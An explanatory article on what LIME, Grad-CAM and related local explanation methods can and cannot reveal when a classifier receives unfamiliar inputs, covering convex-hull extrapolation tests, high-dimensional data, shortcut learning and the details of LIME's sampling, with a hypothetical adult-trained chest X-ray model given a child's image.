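# What LIME, Grad-CAM and other local explanations show, and fail to show, when a model meets unfamiliar inputs

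## Local explanations and what they were expected to show

Local explanation methods try to identify which parts of an input drove a single prediction by a machine-learning model. The explanation is usually a heatmap laid over the image for a photograph, or a few highlighted words for a text. Two of the best-known methods, LIME and Grad-CAM, date from 2016, and their inventors offered them as a way for people to judge when to trust a model. That judgment is harder when the input is unfamiliar, meaning unlike the model's training data. Can the explanation alert a user that the prediction rests on little or no relevant training?

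### Classifiers, scores and probabilities

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. The input is a set of numbers called features, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, the count of each word in a document, or a patient's age and temperature. The classifier uses these features to compute a score for every class and predicts the class with the highest score. An algorithm sets the scoring rule by going through many labelled examples, the training data, and adjusting the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the correct classes tend to score highest.

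Scores can be of any size, so many classifiers convert them into probabilities with a function called softmax. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, give the standard form, where $S_c$ is the score for class $c$ and the sum runs over all classes:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Suppose a photo classifier scores a picture 4 for dog, 2 for cat and 1 for horse. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. If the cat and horse scores each drop by 2, the probability of dog rises to about 98%, although the dog score has not changed. Simonyan and colleagues worked with the raw scores for this reason. The probabilities must also add up to one across the listed classes, so even for a photo of a chair, the classifier divides the full probability among dog, cat and horse. Chest X-ray systems often score each finding separately,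 since a patient can have pneumonia and a tumour at once, but their list of findings is also fixed.

Developers evaluate the trained model on test data, which are labelled examples held back from training. As Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, they typically create the training and test sets by splitting one collection at random, so both come from the same distribution, with the same sources in the same proportions. Test accuracy therefore estimates how well the model will do on more inputs of that kind, but it doesn't guarantee performance on other kinds.

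### Why the reasons are hard to read

Some models are simple enough to read. Lipton mentions the credit-scoring company FICO, which trains logistic regression, in essence a weighted sum, on features such as debt ratio and number of late payments. Anyone with access to the weights can see whether late payments raise or lower the score. A deep neural network can't be read this way, because it passes the input through many layers of arithmetic and has millions of parameters. The eight chest X-ray models in *From Adults to Children* (2026), by Inácio, Proença and Neves, have between 4 million and 87 million each, and a single parameter rarely means anything to a radiologist. Size matters more than type, and Lipton argues that a linear model with enough features, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

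Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". Larger models need a substitute. Lipton distinguishes transparency, which addresses the question "how does the model work?", from post-hoc explanation, which is computed after training without changing the model and addresses the question "what else can the model tell me?"

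Post-hoc explanation lets a developer keep the accuracy of an opaque model, but the explanations can be plausible and still misdescribe why the model acted as it did. Lipton illustrates this risk with a game-playing system whose designers trained a second model to put the system's strategy into words, using explanations from human players as the target.

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers a model's behaviour in general, while a local explanation covers one prediction on one input. Simonyan and colleagues produced an example of each from a network they had trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They first searched for an artificial image that maximised the score for a class, to illustrate the class as the network had learned it. They then ranked the pixels of a single real photograph by their influence on the score.

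That ranking is an example of attribution, which gives each part of an input a number meant to measure how much that part mattered to the prediction. A saliency map shows the attributions for an image as a heatmap. Lipton warns that such a map holds only for its own image, and that after moving one pixel the map may look very different.

### LIME, Grad-CAM and their relatives

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The method cuts the input into recognisable pieces, such as words or patches of similar pixels, and makes thousands of altered copies with some of the pieces missing. It runs the classifier on every copy and fits a small linear model, the surrogate, to the outputs, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The surrogate's weights are the explanation, a short list of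 words or patches that pushed the prediction up or down. LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any kind of classifier, which is what "model-agnostic" means. Ribeiro and colleagues ask the surrogate to match the classifier closely only around the input in question, which in practice means on the altered copies. They call this local fidelity.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) instead uses values from inside the network. The method, Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping, applies to convolutional neural networks, a common design for image recognition. Their layers produce grids of numbers called feature maps, each marking where a visual pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM measures how strongly the score for a class responds to each map in the last convolutional layer, then adds the maps together, weighting each map by that response. The result is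 a coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells in two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. Stretching this grid over the image gives a heatmap of the regions that counted in favour of the class.

Several related methods appear in the same debates. Plain gradients, the method of Simonyan and colleagues, rate each pixel by how much a tiny change in it would alter the class score. Integrated Gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), accumulates such gradients along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real input. SHAP, the method of Lundberg and Lee, uses a rule from game theory to divide the difference between the model's actual prediction and its average prediction among the features. All of these methods take the class as given, so a user who asks what counted towards "pneumonia" gets a map for pneumonia whether or not that was a sensible prediction.

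### The original promise

Ribeiro and colleagues built their case on two kinds of trust: trusting a prediction enough to act on it, and trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. To illustrate the first, they described a doctor whose software predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor decides whether those are good reasons. For the second, they proposed showing the user a small, varied set of explained predictions, which an algorithm picks to cover the features that matter most across the data.

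They had two failures in mind, data leakage and dataset shift. Data leakage occurs when the training data contain a clue that will be missing in real use. They cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the outcome. This would be very hard to notice in the raw data and predictions, but easy to spot if the ID number appeared in a list of reasons for a diagnosis. Dataset shift is a difference between the training data and the data the model later receives.

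The LIME paper's example of dataset shift is a classifier that sorts messages from internet discussion groups into Christianity and atheism. It scored 94% on held-out messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier scored 57.3%, not far above chance.

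The example shows LIME's value, because the held-out accuracy did not reveal the problem. LIME showed that the classifier relied on the word "Posting", but recognizing this as a fault took a reader who knew that the word has nothing to do with religion. Ribeiro and colleagues say that people use prior knowledge of the subject to accept or reject a prediction. The input LIME explained was an ordinary message from the old collection. The explanation revealed a reliance that would fail on messages from elsewhere, but it did not identify any message as unusual. The same is true of their experiment with a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

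Selvaraju and colleagues were concerned that deep networks fail "without warning or explanation". They thought the purpose of an explanation depends on how good the system is. Explanations of a weak system help researchers find its failure modes, while explanations of one about as good as people should establish "appropriate trust" in users. Once systems surpassed people, the researchers hoped, machines would teach people. To study failure modes, they applied a sharper variant of Grad-CAM to photographs that VGG-16, a well-known network, had misclassified. Some errors came from ambiguities in the dataset's classes, and predictions that had looked absurd often had an understandable basis in the image.

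To study dataset bias, they trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each from an image search engine. It did well on held-out search results but reached only 82% at test time. Grad-CAM heatmaps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, so the network had learned a stereotype. The researchers added male nurses and female doctors, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained. The new model reached 90% on a more balanced test set. By their account, they already knew from labelled test images that the network generalised badly, and Grad-CAM helped them see why.

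In another example from the LIME paper, a Google network labelled a picture of an acoustic guitar "electric guitar" with 32% probability, ahead of "acoustic guitar" with 24%. LIME highlighted the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues write that such an explanation "enhances trust in the classifier" even though the top prediction is wrong, because the network is not behaving unreasonably. That may be fair in this case, but it means a sensible-looking explanation can raise a user's confidence when the model is wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of appropriate trust. Lipton noted in the same year that people may care about which examples a model gets right as well as how many, and this kind of trust is at stake when inputs are unfamiliar.

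### An adult model and a child's X-ray

In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses a classifier trained only on adult chest X-rays, and a doctor gives it the chest X-ray of a four-year-old. The classifier returns "pneumonia" with a probability of 93%, along with a heatmap that highlights the lower right lung, a plausible place for pneumonia. What can the doctor conclude from the heatmap about whether the training data covered cases like this one?

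The case is invented but plausible. Children account for under 1% to about 3% of the images in the large public chest X-ray collections, according to *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging*, a 2026 review. In *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026) gathered 20 studies that had applied adult-trained imaging AI to children without adapting it. Eighteen reported worse performance, and results were worst for children aged two and under.

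All eight of the models Inácio and colleagues tested did worse on children than on adults. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. Random guessing gives 50%. Averaged over five diagnostic labels, the best models fell from about 92% on adults to a little under 80% on children. Another model fell from 81% to 39% in the version where the researchers trained only its final layer. The adult and child images came from different datasets, so age may not account for the whole drop.

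A model can still be right about unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial tool, developed on adult X-rays, on 958 children aged 2 to 14. Much like the invented system, it outputs a map of the suspicious area and a score from 0 to 100 for each finding. Its AUC was 94%. Yet one four-year-old had a malformation of the blood and lymph vessels in the chest wall, which was not among the ten findings on the tool's list. The tool marked the right area but labelled it as fluid around the lung and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), so a doctor who checked only the location would have missed the error.

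Heatmaps can also stay mostly within the relevant part of an image while accuracy falls. In *CNNs trained with adult data are useful in pediatrics*, Rollan-Martinez-Herrera, Díaz and colleagues (2024) took a pneumonia network trained only on adults and ran it on 5,856 X-rays of children aged one to five. The AUC was 95% on adults and 82% on the children. On the children's images, the Grad-CAM heat stayed mostly inside the chest, and in the median image it covered 2.3% of the area outside. Rollan-Martinez-Herrera and colleagues find the result encouraging, and it may well be for a network that had never trained on children. But a doctor looking for heat outside the chest would have had little reason to suspect a problem. The researchers measured this only on the children, so we can't tell from the study whether the maps differed from those for adults.

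The doctor might still be able to spot a problem from the heatmap. Children's chests differ from adults' in ways that could mislead a model. Agarwal and colleagues suggest, for instance, that the shadow of the thymus, a gland that is large in early childhood, may be mistaken for an enlarged heart. If unfamiliar anatomy draws a model towards the wrong features, the heatmap should sometimes highlight odd places, and a doctor used to children's X-rays would notice. But the heatmap might instead highlight the lung just as it would for an adult, and then the doctor couldn't tell from it whether the prediction was based on thousands of similar cases or none. How much the doctor can infer from the heatmap depends on how often each of these happens.

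## What makes an input unfamiliar to a model

An input can be unlike the training data in at least four ways, and a test for one can miss the others. The input may lie outside the range of the training data, or inside that range but in a part with few examples. It may come from a source or a class of things that the training data left out. Or it may look ordinary, but a cue the model relies on no longer predicts the answer well.

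### Four kinds of unfamiliarity

For a single feature such as age, the training data range from the youngest patient to the oldest. The convex hull extends this idea to many features. Each training example is a point whose coordinates are its features, and *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) defines the hull as the set of all convex combinations of these points, which are weighted averages whose weights are never negative and add up to one. The hull is a line segment in one dimension and a polygon in two. In the convex-hull sense, a model interpolates when the input lies inside the hull and extrapolates when it lies outside. The paper uses a separate term, hyperpolation, for points outside even the infinite flat space that the data span. If every training patient had the same blood pressure, a patient with any other blood pressure would lie outside that space, and the data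 would contain no information about the effect of blood pressure.

An input inside the hull may still have no similar training examples. If all the training patients are aged 20 to 40 or 60 to 80, a 50-year-old is inside the hull but has no near neighbours. *Everything all at once* (2025), a paper on environmental exposures such as pesticides, warns that regions inside the hull may contain little or no data. The alternative is to define familiarity by density, roughly the number of training examples near the input. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) takes this view, describing interpolation as prediction where the training data are dense enough.

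An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source or class of things than the training data. Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, mention an object classifier that labels a scan of a liver as a truck with 100% confidence. In their view, whether an input is OOD depends on the model's scope, meaning the task its training set defines. The scope and the convex hull of the training data may each include regions that the other does not.

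The remaining kind involves a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model is used. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. Ink is good evidence of cancer in those images, but not when the network is part of the diagnosis and no doctor has yet marked the skin. The LIME paper's newsgroup classifier also relied on a shortcut, the word "Posting".

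Any two of the four notions of unfamiliarity can disagree about an input, as a made-up classifier shows. It sorts skin lesions into cancers and moles using two features, the patient's age and whether there is ink around the lesion. The training patients come from one clinic and are aged 20 to 40 or 60 to 80, with plenty at every age in those ranges. The clinic's doctors ink most cancers and very few moles. Each new patient below is unfamiliar in exactly one of the four senses.

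| New patient | Outside the hull | Low density | OOD | Shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 50, same clinic, inked cancer | no | yes | no | no |
| Aged 81, same clinic, inked cancer | yes | no | no | no |
| Aged 30, insect bite without ink | no | no | yes | no |
| Aged 30, same clinic, inked mole, after the doctors start inking every lesion | no | no | no | yes |

The last patient's record is identical to many training records, so no measurement of it could reveal that the relation between ink and cancer has changed. One could still call the patient OOD because of that change. The insect bite can't be detected from these two features either, though a photograph might show it.

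### Testing whether an input lies outside the hull

Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022), in *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, give an example with two features. The patients in a training set are between 25 and 60 years old, but those in one ethnic group are all between 30 and 40. A 50-year-old from that group is within the overall age range but outside the hull, because no weighted average of the training patients matches both features. If members of the group are coded as 1 and everyone else as 0, a weighted average equals 1 only when all the weight goes to members, and their ages always average between 30 and 40.

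Nobody can check this by eye for 20 or 30 features, so Yousefzadeh and Cao treat it as an optimisation problem. Given training examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a new input $x$, an algorithm looks for the weights $\alpha_i$ that bring the weighted average as close to $x$ as possible:

$$\min_{\alpha}\ \Big\| \sum_{i} \alpha_i x_i - x \Big\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

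The average closest to the input $x$, written $x^h$, is the projection of the input onto the hull. If the distance between $x$ and $x^h$ is zero, the input is inside the hull. Otherwise, the distance measures how far outside it lies, and the difference $x^h - x$ gives how much each feature would have to change to bring the input into the hull.

In this basic form, the projection may be a patient who could not exist. For the 50-year-old, with age in years, the nearest point of the hull is a person just under 50 who is half a member of the group, at a distance of about 0.5. Yousefzadeh and Cao therefore add a constraint that keeps categories whole. The nearest point is then a 50-year-old outside the group, at a distance of 1, all of it in group membership. If the search is restricted to members of the group, the nearest point is a 40-year-old, at a distance of 10, all of it in age. The patient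 is outside the hull in all three versions, but the distance and direction differ greatly. The distance also depends on the units, since measuring age in decades would change that 10 to 1. King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, avoid this problem by dividing each feature's difference by that feature's range before averaging.

Yousefzadeh and Cao ran the test on several well-known datasets. One was the Adult income data, a set of census records for predicting a person's income, with 32,561 people in the training set and 16,281 in the test set. About half of the test set (52%) lay outside the hull. For 45% of the test set, changing continuous features such as age, education and working hours was enough to reach the hull. On average, years of education had to change by 29% and weekly hours by 27%. For the other 7%, no training example had the same combination of gender,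 race, native country, marital status and work class.

More data did not remove the problem. Yousefzadeh and Cao took over a million records of patients with HIV from the Veterans Affairs healthcare system, with 23 features each. They used 838,860 records as the training set, and about 15% of the remaining 209,715 were outside the hull. One of these patients was a 59-year-old man with a body mass index of 15.6 and a kidney filtration rate of 5, where anything below 60 indicates kidney disease. His projection had an age of 54, a body mass index of 19.9 and a filtration rate of 88. A model would have to estimate this man's prospects from much healthier patients.

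These percentages count inputs outside the hull, not mistakes. Yousefzadeh and Cao write that a sample outside the hull need not be OOD, and the test records in both datasets came from the same collections as the training records. How much extrapolation counts as a lot is also debatable. In a credit dataset from FICO, 54% of test records were outside the hull, and Yousefzadeh and Cao call the extent of extrapolation significant. Yousefzadeh and Mollick found that the outside records in the same dataset were, on average, 1.5% of the hull's diameter away from it, which they call negligible compared with image data.

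### The dispute over high dimensions

The hull test runs into trouble when inputs have many features. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that above about 100 dimensions a new sample almost surely lies outside the hull. They start from a theorem about $N$ points drawn at random from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of the others behaves as follows:

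$$p(\text{inside}) \to \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N > 2^{d/2}/d \\ 0 & \text{if } N < 2^{d/2}/d \end{cases}$$

At 100 dimensions the threshold is already about 11 trillion examples. A colour photograph of just 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that the volume of high-dimensional shapes concentrates near their boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, more than 99% of the volume is in the outermost 5% of the radius. New points therefore nearly always fall close to the edge, where the convex hull of a finite sample rarely reaches, even when they come from the same distribution as the sample.

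Real photographs have regularities that random points in a ball lack, and Balestriero and colleagues tested in two ways whether these keep photographs inside the hull. In simulations, they placed the data on a one-dimensional path that wound through many dimensions. This didn't reduce the number of examples needed, because that number depends on the smallest flat space that contains the whole path. They then took 512 features that a standard image network computes and checked random subsets of them. With 10 features, 90% of test photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, were inside the hull. The share fell to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30.

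Image classifiers are nonetheless accurate on such test sets, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that hull membership doesn't indicate how well a model will perform. Yousefzadeh and Mollick found similar evidence with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Every test image was outside the hull, yet a trained network classified more than 90% correctly. When they replaced each test image with its projection onto the hull, accuracy dropped to 33%, because most projections were vague blends that people would also struggle to classify. A hospital that ran the hull test on raw X-ray pixels would probably find that images of both adults and children were outside the hull.

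Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022) reply in *Should Machine Learning Models Report to Us When They Are Clueless?* that many applications use only 10 to 50 features, and that extrapolation can be frequent without being trivial. They want systems to report extrapolation case by case and leave experts to judge it, since it "may lead to good and bad decisions". This is a fair defence of the test for census or patient records, but it does little to defend the test for images.

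For images, the distance from the hull may be more useful than whether the image is outside it. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) discusses adding a margin around the hull to make the boundary less conservative. The CIFAR-10 test images ranged from 1% to 27% of the hull's diameter away from it. Yousefzadeh and Mollick also found that distance from the hull of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, separated most MNIST test images from CIFAR-10 photographs. This is an easy case, however, because digits differ from photographs much more than a child's chest X-ray differs from an adult's.

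### Measuring in a learned feature space

Distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to similarity. The CIFAR-10 images farthest from the hull in pixel space were mostly very white or very black. A neural network turns pixels into features, layer by layer, and several researchers have proposed measuring familiarity in those features instead.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, used this idea to challenge Balestriero and colleagues. For several small image networks, Bonnasse-Gahot took the 128 numbers in the last layer before the output and compressed them with an autoencoder, a second network that reduces its input to a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Four or eight numbers preserved nearly all of the classification accuracy. In this compressed space, the great majority of test images were inside the hull.

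Compression probably doesn't settle the question. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight compression methods to the corners of a high-dimensional cube. No corner lies in the hull of the others, but the resulting two-dimensional maps lost that information, so points can end up "inside" because of the compression. Bonnasse-Gahot replies, reasonably, that the uncompressed space can mislead too. If two neurons respond most strongly to different values of a single quantity, their pair of responses follows a curve as the quantity moves between two training values. The intermediate inputs therefore lie off the straight line that joins the training points. They are between the training examples when described by the quantity but outside the hull when described by the neurons' responses, so hull membership depends on the choice of coordinates.

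Bonnasse-Gahot's more useful finding is that distance to the nearest training example predicted errors better than hull membership did. Using 16 numbers instead of four or eight made this comparison possible, because only about half of the test images were then inside the hull. Images inside the hull but far from any training example were more likely to be misclassified, while images just outside it but close to a training example were usually classified correctly. This pattern was less consistent for the weakest networks. All the test images also came from the same collections as the training images, so the experiment doesn't show how well distance predicts errors on OOD inputs.

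Yousefzadeh (2023), in *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*, also uses a hull, but builds a separate one for each class in the feature space of the network's last layer. On CIFAR-10, choosing the class with the nearest hull was right 94.40% of the time, compared with 94.37% for the network's ordinary output. For a large network with 1,000 classes, finding the nearest point on a hull took about 100 milliseconds.

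Yousefzadeh also shows why a high softmax probability is no sign of familiarity. In feature space, decision boundaries separate the regions that the network assigns to different classes. If an input is at least a distance $\delta$ from every boundary of its region, and there are $n$ classes, then

$$\max_c P_c \ \ge\ \frac{e^{\rho\delta}}{e^{\rho\delta} + n - 1}$$

where $\rho$ is a constant that depends only on the weights of the last layer. In one ten-class network $\rho$ was 0.876, so any input more than 5.07 from the boundaries would get a probability of at least 90%. The distance to the training data does not appear in the formula. The 93% for pneumonia on the four-year-old's X-ray could come from a point far from every training example.

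A learned feature space can miss what makes an input unusual, because the network learned its features to tell its own classes apart and may discard other information. A network trained only on adults may not learn to represent age, so a child's X-ray could land among the adult ones. An inked mole would probably land among the inked cancers, because the network relies on ink. OOD detectors that score inputs by their distances in this space have the same limit.

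### Why unfamiliarity matters

Training data constrain a model only where there are data. Suppose the training set has four points, with inputs 0, 1, 9 and 10 and an output equal to the input in each case. The straight line $f(x) = x$ passes through all four. So does the curve

$$g(x) = x + 0.01\,x(x-1)(x-9)(x-10)$$

because the added term is zero at each training input. Both models fit the data perfectly, and they give these predictions elsewhere:

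| Input | Position | Line | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | between close neighbours | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 5 | inside the hull, in the gap | 5 | 9 |
| 12 | outside the hull | 12 | 19.9 |
| 15 | farther outside | 15 | 78 |

The models nearly agree close to the data, disagree in the empty middle of the hull, and disagree much more beyond its edge. The four points give no reason to prefer either model. An explanation based on slopes would have the same problem, because at 15 the line has a slope of 1 and the curve has a slope of about 33, and each figure is correct for its own model.

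King and Zeng make this point about political forecasts, with a straight line and a quadratic curve that are indistinguishable within the range of the data. They also prove a general limit on the disagreement. Take two models $g_1$ and $g_2$ that give about the same answer at a point $x^*$ where data are plentiful, and let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be the steepest slopes each can have. Moving from $x^*$ to a new input $x$ changes each model's output by at most its steepest slope times the distance, so the gap between them is at most the sum of the two changes:

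$$\| g_1(x) - g_2(x) \| \ \lesssim\ (L_1 + L_2)\, \| x - x^* \|$$

This is an upper limit, and two models may well agree far from the data. But the possible disagreement grows with distance, and King and Zeng stress that choosing the model more carefully doesn't help, because there is no evidence in that region to base the choice on. Confidence intervals don't solve the problem either, since the usual calculation assumes that the model is correct.

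Freiesleben and König (2023) note in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* that models make different predictions in extrapolation regions even when they fit the same data and do equally well on a test set. D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences between neural networks that varied only in arbitrary training choices, such as the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting parameters. The networks did equally well on held-out data but performed differently on stress tests, which probe particular weaknesses or changes in conditions. This happened in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

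D'Amour and colleagues use this result to separate two reasons for relying on a shortcut. The first is that the shortcut carries information that the rest of the input lacks. The ink may reflect things a doctor knew that the photograph doesn't show, so any model that does as well as possible on the training distribution must use it. The second is that the proper features would have been enough, but the data don't distinguish them from the shortcut. The random seed may then determine which one a network uses, and the difference doesn't show up in test accuracy.

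### When extrapolation is correct

A prediction about an unfamiliar input can still be correct. If the true relation in the example above is the straight line, the first model is right at 15 and at 15,000.

Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, study when a model can extrapolate reliably. The usual guarantees limit the error on new data to the error on familiar data plus a penalty for the difference between the two distributions. More training examples don't reduce that penalty, so the guarantees are very weak for large shifts. But Adcock and colleagues prove that for suitable holomorphic functions, which are extremely smooth, the error keeps shrinking as training examples are added, even if all the new inputs lie outside the training region. How far outside they can lie depends on how smooth the function is. In experiments with a formula for the weight of an aircraft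 wing and with the equations of fluid flow, the error on shifted inputs fell as the training set grew, though more slowly than the error on familiar ones.

The guarantee assumes that the true function is smooth, which the training data alone cannot establish. Mathematicians have proved this for many physical systems, but nobody has a comparable result for the relation between the pixels of an X-ray and a diagnosis. The commercial tool that did well on children may have extrapolated successfully from adults, but the evidence for that is its performance when researchers tested it on children's X-rays.

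## LIME: how the local model is fitted and where it samples

LIME builds its explanation only from a classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input, so the explanation reflects only how the classifier behaves where those copies lie. For text and images, the copies are the input with some pieces missing. For tables, LIME by default draws the values of every copy from within the range of the training data. If the input is far outside that range, none of the copies will be near it.

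### From an input to a linear model

LIME first translates the input into an interpretable representation, a list with a 1 for each piece present and a 0 for each piece missing. The pieces of a text are its distinct words, and the pieces of an image are patches called superpixels. Ribeiro and colleagues write $x$ for the input as the classifier receives it and $x'$ for the list. For the original input, every entry of $x'$ is 1.

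LIME then creates the perturbed samples. For each one it switches off a random set of pieces, which gives a new list $z'$. It rebuilds the matching text or image $z$ and records the classifier's output $f(z)$, usually the probability of the class in question. A proximity kernel gives each sample a weight that falls with its distance $D$ from the original:

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

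The kernel width $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight falls. The last step is to fit the linear surrogate $g$ by weighted least squares, so an error on a nearby sample counts for more than the same error on a distant one. The total is the fidelity loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

A surrogate with hundreds of terms could fit well and still be useless to a reader, so the full objective adds a penalty $\Omega(g)$ for complexity:

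$$\xi(x) = \underset{g}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \ \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Ribeiro and colleagues limit the surrogate to $K$ pieces by setting the penalty to zero within that limit and to infinity beyond it. Finding the best $K$ pieces exactly is intractable, so LIME picks them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fits the coefficients of the chosen pieces. With 5,000 samples, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

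LIME's documentation, reproduced on the website uithub, includes a newsgroup message that a classifier assigns to atheism with probability 0.57. The surrogate gives "Host" a coefficient of 0.14 and "NNTP" one of 0.12, so it predicts that removing both words would lower the probability to 0.31. The classifier's output on the shortened message is close to that. A coefficient is thus a prediction of how the model's output would change if part of the input were removed, and anyone who can run the model can test it.

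Local fidelity, or how well the surrogate matches the classifier on the samples, summarises many such tests. The public code measures it with a weighted $R^2$, where $\bar f$ is the weighted average output:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \pi_i\,\big(f(z_i) - g(z'_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i \pi_i\,\big(f(z_i) - \bar f\,\big)^2}$$

A perfect surrogate scores 1. A negative score means that a constant would have predicted the outputs better (*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, 2026).

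The choice of pieces also limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone belongs to the whole picture, so the presence or absence of patches can't explain the prediction. The features that make an image unfamiliar may also span the whole image. A small child's chest has different proportions throughout, so LIME couldn't turn the X-ray into an adult's by removing any single patch.

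### How the samples differ for text and images

For text, the public code picks how many words to delete, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then deletes that many at random. Some copies therefore stay close to the original message, and these have the most influence on the fit. A copy's distance from the original, which determines its weight, depends only on the share of words that remain. At the default kernel width, a copy that has lost 10% of its words gets a weight of about 0.98, one that has lost half gets 0.50, and one that has lost 90% gets 0.02.

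Image samples have the same weights but are much farther from the original. LIME switches each superpixel off with probability one half, independently of the others (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021, *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*). In an image with 100 superpixels, about 96% of the samples then have between 40 and 60 superpixels switched off. Almost no sample has only a few missing, so the "local" explanation of an image describes how the classifier responds to pictures with about half their content gone.

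In the original paper, LIME greyed out missing superpixels. The public code instead fills each one with its own average colour unless the user chooses another colour. This hardly changes a superpixel that is nearly uniform, and Garreau and Mardaoui warn that its coefficient could be near zero even though it matters to the prediction.

They also derive what the coefficients converge to as the number of samples grows. When the kernel is wide enough to give all samples about the same weight, the coefficient of superpixel $j$ is

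$$\beta_j = 2\,\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid z'_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the perturbed samples. Since each patch is present half the time, this is the average output with the patch minus the average output without it. Take a detector that outputs 1 only when a certain shape is fully visible. If the shape spans four superpixels, and a missing superpixel is black, each of the four gets a coefficient of 1/8, because the other three are all visible in only one sample out of eight. All four patches are essential, but a user who saw only the number might conclude that none of them matters much.

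LIME's text and image versions don't use the training data. For the four-year-old's X-ray, LIME would blur random patches of the image and record how the predicted probability of pneumonia changed. It would not compare the image with the adult X-rays in the training set. LIME could pick up signs that the X-ray was unfamiliar only from the classifier's outputs on the blurred images, which may themselves be unlike anything in training.

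### The default version for tables

A table row has no pieces to delete, since a patient always has some age and some blood pressure. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analyse the public code's default solution in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. The code divides each feature's training values into four bins at the quartiles, so that each bin holds about a quarter of the data. The piece for a feature is then a statement that describes the input's bin, such as "age is above 45", and it is present in a sample if the sample's value falls in the same bin.

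The code builds each sample one feature at a time. It picks one of the feature's four bins at random, then draws a value from a Gaussian (bell curve) with the mean and standard deviation of the training values in that bin. The Gaussian is truncated so that the value stays inside the bin, which was a later addition according to the project's GitHub *Releases* page. The lowest bin starts at the smallest training value and the highest ends at the largest, so every sampled value falls within the training range.

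Garreau and von Luxburg describe all the bins as equally likely to be sampled. In Hugging Face's *lime tabular*, a copy of the relevant code, each bin is sampled with the same probability as it has in the training data. For quartiles, the two methods are almost the same unless many training values are tied.

The code draws each feature independently, so the samples don't preserve even strong correlations between features in the training data. LIME may therefore query the model on an elderly patient who weighs as much as an infant.

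The distance between a sample and the input depends only on the number of features that fall in different bins. Let $d$ be the number of features and $k$ the number in different bins. The default kernel width is $0.75\sqrt{d}$, and the code's version of the kernel has an extra 2 in the denominator, so the weight is

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{k}{2 \times 0.75^2\, d}\right) \approx \exp\left(-0.89\,\frac{k}{d}\right)$$

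A sample that shares no bin with the input has $k = d$ and a weight of 0.41. Even the most distant samples therefore have about two fifths of the influence of the closest ones, so the fit is only weakly local.

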